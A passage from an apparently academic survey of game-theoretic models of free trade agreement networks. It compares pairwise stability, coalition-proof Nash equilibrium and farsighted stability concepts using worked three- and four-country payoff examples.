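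*Free Trade Networks* (Furusawa and Konishi 2004), a working-paper version, gives the exact condition. Consumers' utility contains one term that penalises consuming a lot of any single variety and another that penalises consuming a lot of industrial goods in total. Let σ be the ratio of the second term's coefficient to the first's. At σ = 0, demand for each variety is independent of the others, and a higher σ means that buyers switch more readily between varieties. If σ is at most 6 and all countries charge outsiders the same fixed tariff, no higher than the one they would choose without any agreements, then any two countries without an agreement between them gain by signing one, whatever agreements the rest of the world has.

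To see why the condition is needed, we can divide the effect of an agreement on a country into three parts.

- **Consumption.** Consumers usually gain when the tariff on the partner's goods goes.
- **Trade with third countries.** Buyers switch from other foreign goods to the partner's, so the country pays less for imports from everyone else. This effect is always positive for the two signatories, and it comes at the expense of the others.
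- **Trade with the partner.** The country exports more to its partner and imports more from it. Whatever one country gains in this balance, the other loses.

If two countries have equally many agreements, each one's balance with the other is zero, so they usually want to sign. Global free trade is therefore stable, because if only one pair is unlinked, both countries in it have *n* − 2 partners.

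A country with no agreements can lose heavily on balance by signing with a country that has many. Its firms gain few sales in the partner's market, where almost everyone already sells duty-free, while the partner's firms sell much more in the isolated country, where all other foreign firms still pay the tariff. If buyers switch easily between varieties, this loss can outweigh the other two effects. The isolated country then refuses to sign, and the pattern found by Goyal and Joshi is stable here too.

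Furusawa and Konishi illustrate the refusal with twelve countries and σ = 12, but two lemmas in the same paper imply that the isolated country gains by signing at that σ and with the tariff they specify. Their demand functions give the same result, and the isolated country begins to refuse only when σ is somewhat above 20. Keeping σ within the limit of 6 is therefore sufficient for free trade to be the only stable network, but far from necessary with this many countries.

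### The test on the two examples

We can apply the test to the two three-country examples using only the payoffs from the previous section. As before, the endowment figures are gains over having no agreements, in thousandths, and the profit figures are profits multiplied by 16.

| Network | Endowment example | Profit example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | unstable: two countries sign (0 → 12.14 each) | unstable: two countries sign (2.72 → 3.06 each) |
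| One agreement | **stable**: the outsider refuses to sign (11.88 → 7.52) | unstable: insider (3.06 → 3.42) and outsider (2.42 → 2.70) sign |
| Hub and spoke | unstable: the spokes sign (7.52 → 20.83 each), or one spoke leaves (7.52 → 11.88) | unstable: the spokes sign (2.70 → 3.00 each) |
| Complete | **stable**: cutting a link costs each side 13.31 | **stable**: cutting a link costs each side 0.30 |

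In the profit example, only global free trade is pairwise stable, even though insiders earn more than they would under free trade. Pairwise stability depends only on changes of one link at a time, and free trade is two links away from the insiders' position. The relevant alternative for an insider is becoming a hub, which it prefers.

In the endowment example, free trade and a single agreement are both stable. No country wants to exclude another. The insider would more than triple its gain by signing with the outsider, but the outsider refuses because it would lose more at home than it would gain abroad.

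The outsider refuses to sign because the members voluntarily cut their tariffs on it. Suppose instead that every country keeps a tariff of 1/4 on all countries with which it has no agreement, as Article XXIV allows. By signing, the outsider then gains 41.67 in its new partner's market and loses 38.19 at home, so it signs, and free trade becomes the only stable network in the endowment example as well. With three identical countries, tariff cuts that help an outsider can also remove its reason to join.

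Side payments would have a similar effect. Jackson and Wolinsky describe a variant of the test in which two countries sign an agreement if it raises their joint payoff. The insider gains 29.81 by becoming a hub and the outsider loses 4.36 by becoming a spoke, so the insider could compensate the outsider, and only free trade would be stable.

In the profit example, free trade is pairwise stable but may not be stable against larger changes. At a tariff of 0.1, a country that left both of its agreements would fall from 3.00 to 2.42, so free trade passes May's test. (It fails above a tariff of about 0.37.) But if A and B cancelled their agreements with C at the same time, they would become insiders, and each would rise from 3.00 to 3.06. Neither would do this alone, because a country that cancels one agreement becomes a spoke and gets 2.70. Pairwise stability does not consider such joint moves.

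The profit example also needs a fairly low tariff to have a single stable network. Above a tariff of about 0.44, two countries without agreements would rather keep their home markets to themselves, so the empty network is stable too, as in Goyal and Joshi's model with governments that care only about profits.

### Improving paths

Pairwise stability describes networks that would last if they existed. As Nakanishi observed, it does not explain whether or how governments would reach them. Matthew Jackson and Alison Watts partly addressed this in *The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks* (2002) with the improving path, a sequence of networks in which each differs from the one before by a single link. Both countries must agree to add a link, which must leave at least one of them better off and neither worse off. A link can be removed if at least one of the two countries gains from its removal.

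A network is pairwise stable exactly when no improving path leads out of it. Improving paths from any other network lead either to a stable network or into a cycle. Because of such cycles, a stable network need not exist. *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks* (Jackson, 2001) gives results on when one does.

In the profit example, there is only one path from the empty network, apart from which country takes which role. Two countries sign an agreement, one of them signs with the third, and then the two spokes sign with each other, which brings the world to free trade.

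The hub's payoffs along this path are 2.72, 3.06, 3.42 and 3.00. Its second agreement raises its payoff to 3.42 but leads to the last step, in which the other two countries take away its advantage. The hub would have been better off stopping after its first agreement, with 3.06 instead of 3.00. Governments on an improving path do not look that far ahead, an assumption that farsighted versions of the test drop.

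In the endowment example, the path from the empty network is only one step long. Two countries sign an agreement, and the third refuses to join. Global free trade is stable and would give every country more than it has at that point, but no improving path leads to it from the empty network. The third country would have to accept a fall from 11.88 to 7.52 before it could rise to 20.83. Short-sightedness therefore prevents global free trade here, although it helps bring it about in the profit example.

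The outcome in the endowment example therefore depends on the starting point. If the three countries began in free trade, they would stay there. If they began in a hub-and-spoke network, three changes would be profitable, because the spokes could sign with each other or either spoke could end its agreement with the hub. If each change were equally likely, the countries would reach free trade one time in three and otherwise be left permanently with a single agreement.

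With more countries, the order in which they sign can decide the outcome even when the starting point is the same. One example is Goyal and Joshi's model with four countries, A, B, C and D, that start with no agreements. If A signs with B and C signs with D, every country has a partner, and the remaining pairs can sign one after another until there is free trade. But if A, B and C first sign all three agreements among themselves, D faces three crowded markets and refuses to enter any of them. Each agreement on either path benefits the countries that sign it. Each country ends with 0.480 on the first path, while on the second D remains at 0.375 and the others end with 0.469.

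## Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium

Pairwise stability leaves out moves that change several links at once, such as three countries going straight to free trade or two countries jointly dropping the third. Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium (CPNE) allows these moves and includes a rule for deciding which are credible, because a government that has joined a pact may gain by breaking it.

### From Nash to strong Nash to coalition-proof

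Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can benefit by changing strategy alone. In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a much stricter test, strong Nash equilibrium, which requires that no group of players, whatever its size, can change strategies together and all benefit.

Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use the prisoners' dilemma to show why strong Nash equilibrium is too strict. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but it is not a strong one because both players would gain by cooperating, so the game has no strong Nash equilibrium. Yet a pact to cooperate is a poor reason to rule out mutual defection, since the pact would not last when each player would gain by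 breaking it.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, kept the joint moves but counted only those that would hold. They had in mind players who can discuss their plans freely but cannot bind themselves to them. Their definition is recursive, which means that it builds up from small games to large ones:

1. In a game with one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if it gives that player the highest possible payoff.
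2. In a game with *n* players, a set of strategies, one for each player, is *self-enforcing* if it passes the following test for every smaller group. Suppose that everyone outside the group keeps to their strategies. The group's own strategies must then be a coalition-proof equilibrium of the game that its members play among themselves.
3. A set of strategies is a coalition-proof equilibrium of the *n*-player game if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing set gives all *n* players more.

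An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no self-enforcing deviation would benefit everyone who takes part in it. A deviation by one player is always self-enforcing. A deviation by a group is self-enforcing only if no smaller group inside it would gain from a further self-enforcing deviation.

With two players, a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof exactly when no other Nash equilibrium gives both players higher payoffs. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore coalition-proof, because it is the only Nash equilibrium. In general, every strong Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof, and every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

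Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders give the example of three players who each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 each pay player 3 a penny. Whenever player 3's choice is predictable, players 1 and 2 can agree to match it, and neither has any reason to break that agreement. If all three choose at random, players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average, and they can cut that loss to zero by agreeing to show the same face. Neither has any reason to break this agreement either, so the random equilibrium is not coalition-proof.

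### The announcement game

Saggi and Yildiz apply the concept to the announcement game, in which an FTA forms between any two governments that name each other. Each government has four possible announcements, since it can name neither, either one, or both of the other two countries.

The 64 combinations of announcements produce only eight networks. If A and B name only each other, for example, the network is the same whomever C names. Saggi and Yildiz subtract a tiny amount from a government's payoff for each country it names, so that governments do not make pointless announcements. The table shows which networks are Nash equilibria in each example.

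| Network | Announcements | Endowment example | Profit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | nobody names anybody | Nash | Nash |
| One agreement, A–B | A and B name each other, C names nobody | Nash | Nash |
| Hub and spoke, A as hub | A names both, B and C name only A | not Nash: a spoke leaves (7.52 → 11.88) | Nash |
| Complete | everybody names everybody | Nash | Nash |

Nash equilibrium rules out almost nothing here, because one government can cancel agreements alone but cannot create them alone.

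### Why only free trade survives in the endowment example

Saggi and Yildiz's proof takes the remaining networks one at a time. With the payoffs of the endowment example, it runs as follows.

Free trade is coalition-proof. Only the hub has a higher payoff than under free trade, and a country can become the hub only if the other two drop their agreement with each other, which would reduce each of their payoffs from 20.83 to 7.52. Two countries that dropped their agreements with the third would each fall to 12.14. Countries that dropped all their agreements would do worse still, whether or not the others kept theirs. No group gains by deviating, so free trade is also a strong Nash equilibrium.

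**The empty network is not coalition-proof.** A and B can agree to name each other, which raises each from 0 to 12.14. Neither would then break the pact, because that would return it to 0, and neither can add an agreement with C, because C is still naming nobody.

A single agreement between two of the three countries is not coalition-proof, because all three governments can agree to name everybody and move to free trade. Each country's payoff then rises to 20.83, from 12.14 for the insiders and 11.88 for the outsider. This pact holds because no country or pair of countries gains by leaving free trade.

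Pairwise stability and coalition-proofness give different results here only for the single agreement. In the announcement game, three governments can switch to free trade in one step, so the outsider does not have to accept a spoke's lower payoff first.

The proof requires only that a country does better under free trade than as an insider, an outsider or a spoke, and that an insider does better than a country without agreements. Any model with three identical countries and this ranking gives the same result.

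### The same countries without bilateral agreements

To find out whether the right to sign FTAs matters, Saggi and Yildiz compare this game, which they call "bilateralism", with a second one, "multilateralism", in which each government announces only whether it favours liberalising on MFN terms. If all three do, they get free trade. If two do, those two make a joint MFN deal, and the third country free rides on it. If fewer than two do, nothing changes.

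A deal between two countries is not even a Nash equilibrium in this game, because the third country gains 19.13 by staying out and 20.83 by joining. The empty network is a Nash equilibrium, since a single government cannot liberalise alone under these rules. But it is not coalition-proof, because the three countries can move together to free trade, and none would then leave. Free trade is again the only coalition-proof equilibrium.

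Three identical countries therefore reach free trade whether or not FTAs are legal. Goyal and Joshi took the stability of free trade in their model as a sign that bilateral agreements are compatible with it. Saggi and Yildiz suggest instead that the right to sign FTAs makes no difference, because governments that would all gain equally from free trade agree to it directly, without signing bilateral agreements first.

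The result holds by a much wider margin in the FTA game than in the MFN game. A country that stays out of an FTA gets 11.88 instead of 20.83, a loss of 8.95. A country that stays out of an MFN deal loses only 1.70, because its exporters face no discrimination and free riding is almost as good as taking part.

Small differences between countries are enough to tip this balance. Suppose that one country owns less of the two goods it exports than the other two own of theirs. It then has less to gain from access to foreign markets. Saggi and Yildiz's thresholds imply the following:

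- **Up to about 1.5 percent less:** free trade is coalition-proof in both games.
- **Between 1.5 and 3.8 percent less:** free trade is coalition-proof only if FTAs are legal. Otherwise the two larger countries make an MFN deal and the smaller one rides free.
- **More than 3.8 percent less:** free trade fails in both games. If FTAs are legal, the two larger countries sign one with each other. Up to about 5.9 percent, an FTA between the smaller country and one of the larger ones is coalition-proof too.

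In the middle range, FTAs are a strong building bloc in Lake's sense, although the larger countries never sign one there. The threat that they will sign one is enough to bring the smaller country into free trade.

Political pressure can have the same effect even among identical countries. Saggi and Yildiz let governments put extra weight on producers' income. Free trade remains the only coalition-proof outcome at every weight they allow, up to 20 percent extra, if FTAs are legal, but it fails once the extra weight passes 10 percent if FTAs are illegal. When two governments care more about each other's exporters, they cut their MFN tariffs further, which makes free riding more attractive to the third.

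### The profit example: a pact that unravels

The proof for the endowment example does not carry over to the profit example, because insiders earn 3.06 there and free trade gives them only 3.00. If all three countries are naming everybody and A and B agree to drop C, A and B each gain 0.06. Free trade is therefore not a strong Nash equilibrium.

Coalition-proofness also requires checking whether A and B would keep to their pact. C's announcement still names both of them, so each can restore its agreement with C just by naming C again. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

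| | B names only A | B names A and C |
|---|---|---|
| **A names only B** | 3.06, 3.06 | 2.70, 3.42 |
| **A names B and C** | 3.42, 2.70 | 3.00, 3.00 |

A and B face a prisoners' dilemma in which cooperating means excluding C. If B keeps to the pact, A does better by bringing C back, because A then becomes the hub, with C excluded only from B's market, and gets 3.42 instead of 3.06. If B breaks the pact, A again does better by bringing C back, because it then gets 3.00 instead of the 2.70 it would get as a spoke. The same holds for B.

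A and B could also stop naming each other and both name only C. That pact would hold, but it would make C the hub and leave A and B with 2.70 each, so they have no pact that both beats free trade and holds. A country acting alone does not gain either, since it gets 2.70 if it leaves one of its agreements and 2.42 if it leaves both. Free trade gives the largest total, so all three countries cannot gain together, and free trade is therefore coalition-proof.

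The complete network is also the only coalition-proof one. Two countries would leave the empty network by signing an agreement with each other, and the two spokes of a hub-and-spoke network would do the same. The single agreement fails for a different reason than in the endowment example, where all three countries wanted to move to free trade. Here the insiders would refuse that move, but one of them gains by signing with the outsider without its partner's knowledge. The insider's payoff rises from 3.06 to 3.42 and the outsider's from 2.42 to 2.70, and neither would undo the agreement afterwards.

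No strong Nash equilibrium exists in the profit example, because in every network some group would gain by deviating. These deviations form a cycle. Starting from free trade, A and B drop the third country. One of them then signs with the outsider and becomes the hub, and the two spokes sign with each other, which restores free trade. Coalition-proofness rules out the first deviation, because the pact between A and B is the only one of the three that a member would want to break.

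The six positions rank in the same order at every tariff below 1/3, so free trade is the only coalition-proof outcome at each of these tariffs.

### Exclusion incentives that go unused

Nken and Yildiz found the same pattern in their model, where low tariff ceilings give two countries an incentive to exclude the third. Free trade is still coalition-proof at every ceiling, because if two countries excluded the third, each would then want to become the hub. They call this an "unexercised exclusion incentive".

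Nken and Yildiz's result differs from that of Caroline Freund (2000), who found that multilateral tariff cuts make bilateral agreements more attractive relative to free trade. Nken and Yildiz agree that the cuts have this effect. They attribute the difference in results to Freund's model, in which countries could not form a hub-and-spoke network and so had no incentive to break an exclusive agreement.

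In Nken and Yildiz's model, free trade can fail when countries differ in how well they produce their exports, because the weakest exporter prefers to free ride by keeping its tariffs while benefiting from the agreement between the other two. A lower tariff ceiling limits the tariffs it can keep, which makes free riding less attractive. Multilateral tariff cuts therefore make free trade more likely in their FTA game, even though they strengthen the incentive to exclude a country.

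In the model of Lake and colleagues, governments sign agreements over time instead of making a single announcement, and members do act on that incentive when ceilings are low.

### Customs unions

The exclusive free trade agreement (FTA) between A and B fails because either can sign one with C without the other. Members of a customs union cannot do that, since they share one tariff on outsiders. To illustrate the difference, Missios and colleagues note that the United States has signed several FTAs without Mexico and Canada since the three formed their own, while every existing member of the European Union must approve a new member.

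If the countries in the profit example can form only customs unions, free trade is no longer coalition-proof, but a union of any two countries is. Tariffs are fixed in the example, so a union of A and B gives each of them 3.06, the same as an FTA. Starting from free trade, A and B would therefore drop C. Neither could then become the hub, and a country that left the union would get only 2.72, so their agreement holds.

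Such a union is even a strong Nash equilibrium. C would like to break it up by offering A a rival union, but A would still earn 3.06, so it has no reason to switch.

Missios and colleagues proved this for identical countries in a model where governments choose their tariffs and two importers compete for each exporter's good. To check this with their formulas, suppose that buyers stop buying at a price of 1, and that at any given price a country supplies twice as much of the good it exports as of either other good. The payoffs, in thousandths and measured as gains over having no agreements, are then as follows.

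| Position | With FTAs | With customs unions |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 2.40 | not possible |
| Member of the only agreement | 1.29 | 2.18 |
| Free trade | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Spoke | −0.79 | not possible |
| Outsider | −2.27 | −6.68 |

The positions under FTAs rank in the same order as in the profit example, so the same argument applies. Two countries gain by excluding the third, but each then wants to become the hub, so free trade is coalition-proof. Under customs unions, this second deviation doesn't occur, and the exclusion lasts.

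The argument relies on a rule that Missios and colleagues apply but do not state. If A and B have dropped C, and A then names C again without B's consent, A's announcement has no effect. The paper's list of outcomes does not cover this combination of announcements, but the rule fits how customs unions work.

Union members also gain more than FTA members because they set their tariff jointly, charging the outsider about 0.061, compared with 0.024 under an FTA. Missios and colleagues asked whether this higher tariff or the loss of flexibility defeats free trade. They kept the union's tariff at its old level, in the spirit of Article XXIV. Members then gain 1.29, exactly as under an FTA. That still exceeds 0.51, so the union still forms and the third country still stays outside. The rule reduces the harm to the outsider but does not restore free trade, which fails because members cannot sign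 agreements on their own.

Customs unions do not always have this effect. In the endowment example, union members gain 18.75 but would gain 20.83 under free trade, so no two countries want to exclude the third, and free trade remains the only coalition-proof outcome. Saggi, Wong and Yildiz, in *Preferential Trade Agreements and Rules of the Multilateral Trading System*, allow for unequal endowments in the same model. Two countries may then want to exclude the third, but only if they can coordinate their external tariffs, as members of a union do.

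Tariff ceilings change the outcome here too. Nken and Yildiz found that if countries form unions, free trade stops being coalition-proof below a certain ceiling, and a two-country union becomes coalition-proof instead. In the endowment example, this happens at a ceiling of about 0.225, only slightly below the 0.25 tariff that an outsider would choose. The table compares the cases for identical countries.

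| Setting | Do two countries gain by excluding the third? | Coalition-proof with FTAs | Coalition-proof with customs unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment example | no | free trade | free trade |
| Endowment example, ceiling of 0.20 | only as a union | free trade | union of two |
| Endowment example, ceiling of 0.10 | yes | free trade | union of two |
| Profit example | yes | free trade | union of two |
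| Missios and colleagues' model | yes | free trade | union of two |

### Who may break a pact

The main objection to coalition-proofness is that only members of the group that made a pact may break it, while everyone else keeps the same strategy. Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, shows with a three-player game how this can go wrong. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are:

- At the start: 2, 2 and 1.
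- After players 1 and 2 change their strategies together: 3, 3 and 0.
- After player 3 responds: 1, 4 and 1.

Neither player 1 nor player 2 would gain by breaking their pact, so it is a valid deviation under the definition, and the starting point is not coalition-proof. But player 3 would gain by responding, which would leave player 1 with 1 instead of 2. If player 1 had expected this response, it would not have joined the pact.

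Xue also explains why Bernheim and colleagues imposed the restriction. Each further deviation must come from a smaller group than the last, so every chain of deviations ends, and we can define coalition-proofness for large groups in terms of smaller ones. If anyone could respond to any deviation, the definition would be circular.

The objection matters for trade agreements because the case for free trade in the profit example depends on C's earlier announcement. When A breaks its pact with B, A becomes the hub only because C still names A. A country that two others have just shut out might not leave its offer open.

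C would accept anyway, because it gets 2.70 as a spoke and 2.42 as an outsider. Missios and colleagues show that the same is true in their model. Holding C's announcement fixed therefore gives the same result as letting C decide again. In the endowment example, C would refuse, since it gets 11.88 as an outsider and 7.52 as a spoke, but nobody wants to exclude it there.

The restriction determines the result only between these two cases. In the endowment example, when the ceiling on tariffs is between about 0.151 and 0.152, two countries gain very slightly by excluding C, and C does very slightly better as an outsider than as a spoke. Free trade is still coalition-proof, but only because C's old offer stays in place when C would have withdrawn it. A single agreement is also coalition-proof. Nken and Yildiz found such a range in their model and remarked that theory gives no guidance on which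 of the two outcomes to expect.

Xue raises another problem, which he credits to Michael Chwe. A pact fails the test whenever some member would break it, even if the break would leave every member better off than before the pact. Players who looked ahead would welcome such a break. This problem does not affect the profit example. If A breaks the pact, B falls to 2.70, below the 3.00 it had under free trade, so B has good reason not to join.

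The reply is less convincing about what happens after A becomes the hub. B and C, now spokes, would gain by signing with each other. That would bring A down from 3.42 to 3.00, below the 3.06 it would have had by keeping its pact with B. Coalition-proofness does not take the agreement between B and C into account, because C never joined the pact. A government that looked further ahead might therefore keep the pact and go on excluding C.

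## Farsighted stability and the largest consistent set

In the profit example, an insider gains by becoming the hub under pairwise stability and coalition-proofness, even though the spokes' next step would take that gain away. Under farsighted stability, a country instead compares its present payoff with its payoff at the end of the chain of moves.

Aumann and Myerson (2003), in *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions*, which first appeared in 1988, made the case for looking ahead with a three-player game. A player alone earns nothing, any two earn 60 together, and all three earn 72. Suppose players 1 and 2 link up and take 30 each, and player 3 then offers player 1 a link. Aumann and Myerson divide earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could assemble. If player 1 accepted, it would get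 44 and the others 14 each, because players 2 and 3 are not linked and can earn nothing together without player 1. But players 2 and 3 would then link up too, and everyone would end with 24. Player 1 does better to refuse and keep 30. In a passage that Berens and colleagues quote, Aumann and Myerson write that a player considering a new link asks, "Where will it all lead?"

### Direct and indirect dominance

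To answer that question for trade agreements, we need to know which changes countries can make, alone or together. A single country can cancel any of its agreements. Countries acting together can also sign agreements with one another and make several changes in one move.

A network *h* *directly dominates* a network *g* if some group of countries can change *g* into *h* in one move and every member of the group gains. A network *h* *indirectly dominates* *g* if a chain of moves leads from *g* to *h* and, at each step, every country that moves earns more in *h* than in the network it is about to change. Because these countries compare their current payoff with their payoff in *h*, they may accept a loss along the way.

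In the endowment example, a short-sighted outsider C refuses to sign with the insider A. A farsighted C signs if it expects to sign with B next, which would raise its gain from 11.88 to 20.83. A's gain rises from 12.14 to 20.83, and B, once it has become a spoke, also gains from moving to free trade. Free trade therefore indirectly dominates the single agreement, even if countries sign only one agreement at a time.

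### The largest consistent set

Several chains may start from the same network, so a country that makes a move cannot be sure which one the others will follow. Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* deals with this by basing stability on whether a move could turn out badly. It assumes that groups form freely, act in public and cannot make binding contracts, and that any move may provoke a series of responses without limit.

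A network *y* belongs to a *consistent* set if, for every move that some group could make from it, at least one possible ending deters the group. The ending must meet two conditions:

1. It belongs to the set, and it is either the network that the move creates or one that indirectly dominates that network.
2. At least one member of the group earns no more there than in *y*.

The set must contain exactly the networks that pass this test. Chwe proved that one consistent set contains all the others and called it the largest consistent set (LCS).

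We can find the largest consistent set by elimination. We start with every network and remove those from which some group can make a move that no possible ending deters. We then repeat the test, counting only the surviving networks as possible endings. A network that survived the first round may be removed in the second because an ending that deterred a move away from it is no longer available. The procedure stops when a round removes nothing.

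In the endowment example, this takes one round, because no network indirectly dominates free trade. Only a hub earns more than the free-trade payoff of 20.83, so a country A that wants to become the hub would have to take the first step alone. If A cancels both its agreements, B and C are left as insiders earning 12.14 each, which they will not give up to become A's spokes. If A cancels only its agreement with B, C becomes the hub, with A and B as its spokes. A then needs B to drop C and sign with A instead, but B has no reason to switch because it earns 7.52 as a spoke whichever country is the hub.

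Possible later moves therefore do not deter a group from bringing about free trade. From the empty network or a single agreement, all three countries gain by moving to free trade together. From a hub-and-spoke network, the two spokes gain by signing with each other. This eliminates every network except free trade. Free trade survives because the countries may return to it after any move away, leaving those who moved with no gain.

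The single agreement drops out of the largest consistent set only because three countries can act together. If at most two could, the three single agreements would stay in the set alongside free trade. If A and C signed, C would become a spoke and could cancel immediately, since it earns more as an outsider. A might therefore end up back where it started, with no gain, and that possibility is enough to deter it from signing.

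### Customs unions and MFN deals

Berens and colleagues apply the concept to the endowment model with a longer list of arrangements, sixteen in all. Nine are two-country arrangements, because each pair of countries can sign an FTA, form a customs union or cut tariffs together on MFN terms. The other seven are the network without agreements, three hub-and-spoke networks, and free trade reached through FTAs, a customs union or an MFN deal.

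The three forms of free trade give the same payoffs, but they differ in which agreements remain when a country withdraws. A country that has a separate FTA with each of the other two can cancel one FTA and keep the other. If a country leaves a customs union or an MFN deal among all three, the other two still have an agreement with each other.

With identical countries, the LCS consists of the three forms of free trade. The proof follows the same steps as above, and the move to free trade through FTAs eliminates the other thirteen regimes. If countries can make only MFN deals, and not FTAs or customs unions, free trade is again the only stable outcome. Every country prefers free trade to any other regime in that case because no country can become a hub.

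The possibility of gaining nothing is enough to deter A from leaving MFN free trade. If A leaves, B and C are left with an MFN deal that gives them 4.46 each. They would rather be A's spokes, which would give them 7.52 each and A 41.95, so the hub-and-spoke network indirectly dominates MFN free trade. But MFN free trade is still in the largest consistent set, because all three countries might instead return to it from the deal between B and C, and A would then have gained nothing.

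The result for identical countries also depends on C being indifferent between A and B as hubs, which stopped B from making itself the hub. A country that owns less of its export goods makes a better partner, because it exports little and imports much. Suppose A is slightly larger than B and C. If B cancels its agreement with C, A becomes the hub, but C now strictly prefers to be a spoke of B. C drops A and signs with B, which makes B the hub. When Berens and colleagues allow FTAs and MFN deals but no customs unions, free trade is therefore the only stable outcome if and only if the countries are exactly symmetric.

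Customs unions help keep free trade stable in some cases. If two countries are larger than the third by the same amount, free trade remains the only stable outcome until the size difference reaches about 4.5 percent. But if one country is larger than the other two, hub-and-spoke networks centred on a smaller country enter the largest consistent set at a difference of 0.13 percent, the smallest tested.

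Free trade can also be stable among farsighted countries when it is not coalition-proof. Berens and colleagues compare the two concepts when only MFN deals are possible and one country owns between 15 and 37 percent more than each of the other two. The only coalition-proof outcome is a deal between the two smaller countries, because a small country gains by leaving free trade and free riding on a deal between the other two. But the small country left in that deal would rather have no agreement than cut its tariffs with the large country alone. If it cancels the deal, all three countries gain by returning to free trade. A small country that foresees this has no reason to leave, so free trade is the only member of the LCS.

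### Sectoral agreements

Chochua and colleagues keep countries identical and add a fourth good to the endowment model. Firms in every country make their own varieties of it. Any two countries can agree to cut their tariffs on this good alone, on MFN terms, and the third can join the agreement without their consent.

Without such sectoral agreements, the LCS again contains only free trade, through either FTAs or a customs union. With them, it also contains hub-and-spoke networks in which the two spokes have a sectoral agreement with each other. The proof covers the case of at least three firms per country and an elasticity of substitution (how readily buyers switch between varieties) of 2.

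Suppose that A is the hub and the spokes B and C consider signing a full FTA, which would bring free trade. They would both gain from it, but A could respond:

1. A cancels its agreement with C, which makes B the hub and A and C its spokes.
2. A and C cancel their agreements with B, so no agreements remain.
3. All three countries agree to the original network, with A as hub and a sectoral agreement between B and C.

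C joins the second step because it does better as A's spoke with a sectoral agreement than as B's spoke without one. The sectoral agreement thus breaks the tie that protects free trade in the endowment example. B and C are not sure to gain from signing, since they may end up where they started.

Coalition-proofness rules these networks out because it lets only B and C reconsider their FTA, and neither wants to. The difference matters little for total world welfare, which is almost the same as under free trade. If buyers do not switch easily between varieties, the gains from the sectoral agreement are too small to persuade C, and only free trade is stable.

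### Where the set excludes nothing

In the profit example, the LCS contains all eight networks. The table lists every kind of move that immediately benefits all the countries making it. Each can be followed by a response that benefits the responders but leaves one of the original movers no better off than before the first move.

| Starting network | Move that pays at once | Possible response | Result |
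|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | A and B drop C (3.00 → 3.06 each) | A signs with C | B is a spoke with 2.70 |
| A–B only | A and C sign (3.06 → 3.42 and 2.42 → 2.70) | B and C sign | A has 3.00 under free trade |
| A as hub | B and C sign (2.70 → 3.00 each) | A and B drop C | C is an outsider with 2.42 |
| A as hub | B and C both cancel with A (2.70 → 2.72 each) | A and B sign | C is an outsider with 2.42 |
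| A as hub | B and C drop A and sign with each other (2.70 → 3.06 each) | B signs with A | C is a spoke with 2.70, as before |
| Empty | A and B sign (2.72 → 3.06 each) | A signs with C | B is a spoke with 2.70 |
| Empty | all three move to free trade (2.72 → 3.00 each) | A and B drop C | C is an outsider with 2.42 |

Free trade is in the largest consistent set because two countries fear excluding the third, for the same reason that free trade is coalition-proof. But the exclusive agreement is in this set as well, because an insider that becomes the hub may soon end up back in free trade.

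The empty network is stable for much weaker reasons. A and B could each gain 0.34 by signing, but the possibility that one of them might end up 0.02 below its starting point deters them. All three countries would also gain by moving straight to free trade, but each must consider that the other two might later exclude it. The concept assigns no probabilities to these outcomes, so a small and unlikely loss can deter a group from pursuing a large gain.

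Chwe called the concept weak, "not so good at picking out, but ruling out with confidence". We can dismiss a network outside the set because at least one move away from it is not deterred. For a network inside the set, we know only that farsighted countries might stay there. The concept gives a sharp prediction in the endowment example, where it rules out seven of the eight networks, but no prediction in the profit example.

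Vannetelbosch and Mauleon (2003), in *Farsightedness and Cautiousness in Coalition Formation*, propose a narrower version, the largest cautious consistent set, in which players give some weight to every ending that remains possible. This changes the fifth row of the table. If B and C drop A and sign with each other, neither can end below the 2.70 it has as a spoke, and either may do better. They would therefore do so, which eliminates the hub-and-spoke networks. Then no possible ending deters A and B from dropping C, or from signing when there are no agreements, so free trade and the empty network are eliminated in the next round. Only the three single agreements remain. An insider is still deterred from signing with the outsider, because its two spokes might then drop it and sign with each other.

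### Farsighted stable sets

Nakanishi reached a similar outcome using a different method, which combined indirect dominance with a much older concept, the stable set of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A set of networks is a *farsighted stable set* if no network in it indirectly dominates another network in it, and every network outside it is indirectly dominated by at least one network in it.

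Suzuki and Muto (2000), in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that such a set always lies inside the largest consistent set. In the prisoners' dilemma, the two concepts give the same outcomes. If the players can move only separately, mutual cooperation is stable as well as mutual defection, because a player who defects must expect the other to do the same. If they can also move together, only mutual cooperation is stable.

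The two concepts also agree in the endowment example, where free trade is the only member of the farsighted stable set. In the profit example they differ, because the farsighted stable set contains only the three single agreements. It meets both conditions:

- No single agreement indirectly dominates another. To get from A–B to A–C, C would need A's help, and A earns 3.06 in both.
- Some single agreement indirectly dominates every other network. From free trade, two countries drop the third. From the empty network, two countries sign. From a hub-and-spoke network, the spokes drop the hub and sign with each other.

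Free trade cannot belong to any farsighted stable set here. If it did, the set would have to exclude the single agreements, because they indirectly dominate free trade. The set would then have to contain a hub-and-spoke network, because only hub-and-spoke networks indirectly dominate the single agreements. But free trade indirectly dominates hub-and-spoke networks, so the set would have to exclude them as well.

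Nakanishi's results are for Goyal and Joshi's model with four countries and a fixed tariff. At most two countries can move at a time, but they can change several agreements at once.

When the tariff is high enough to stop trade, the farsighted stable set contains only free trade. Under pairwise stability, by contrast, a club of three can leave the fourth country isolated. A farsighted fourth country accepts the loss from its first agreement, from 0.3750 to 0.3733. That agreement takes sales in the member's market from the other two members' firms, which gives those members more reason to move to free trade. The fourth country then signs with them as well, which completes free trade.

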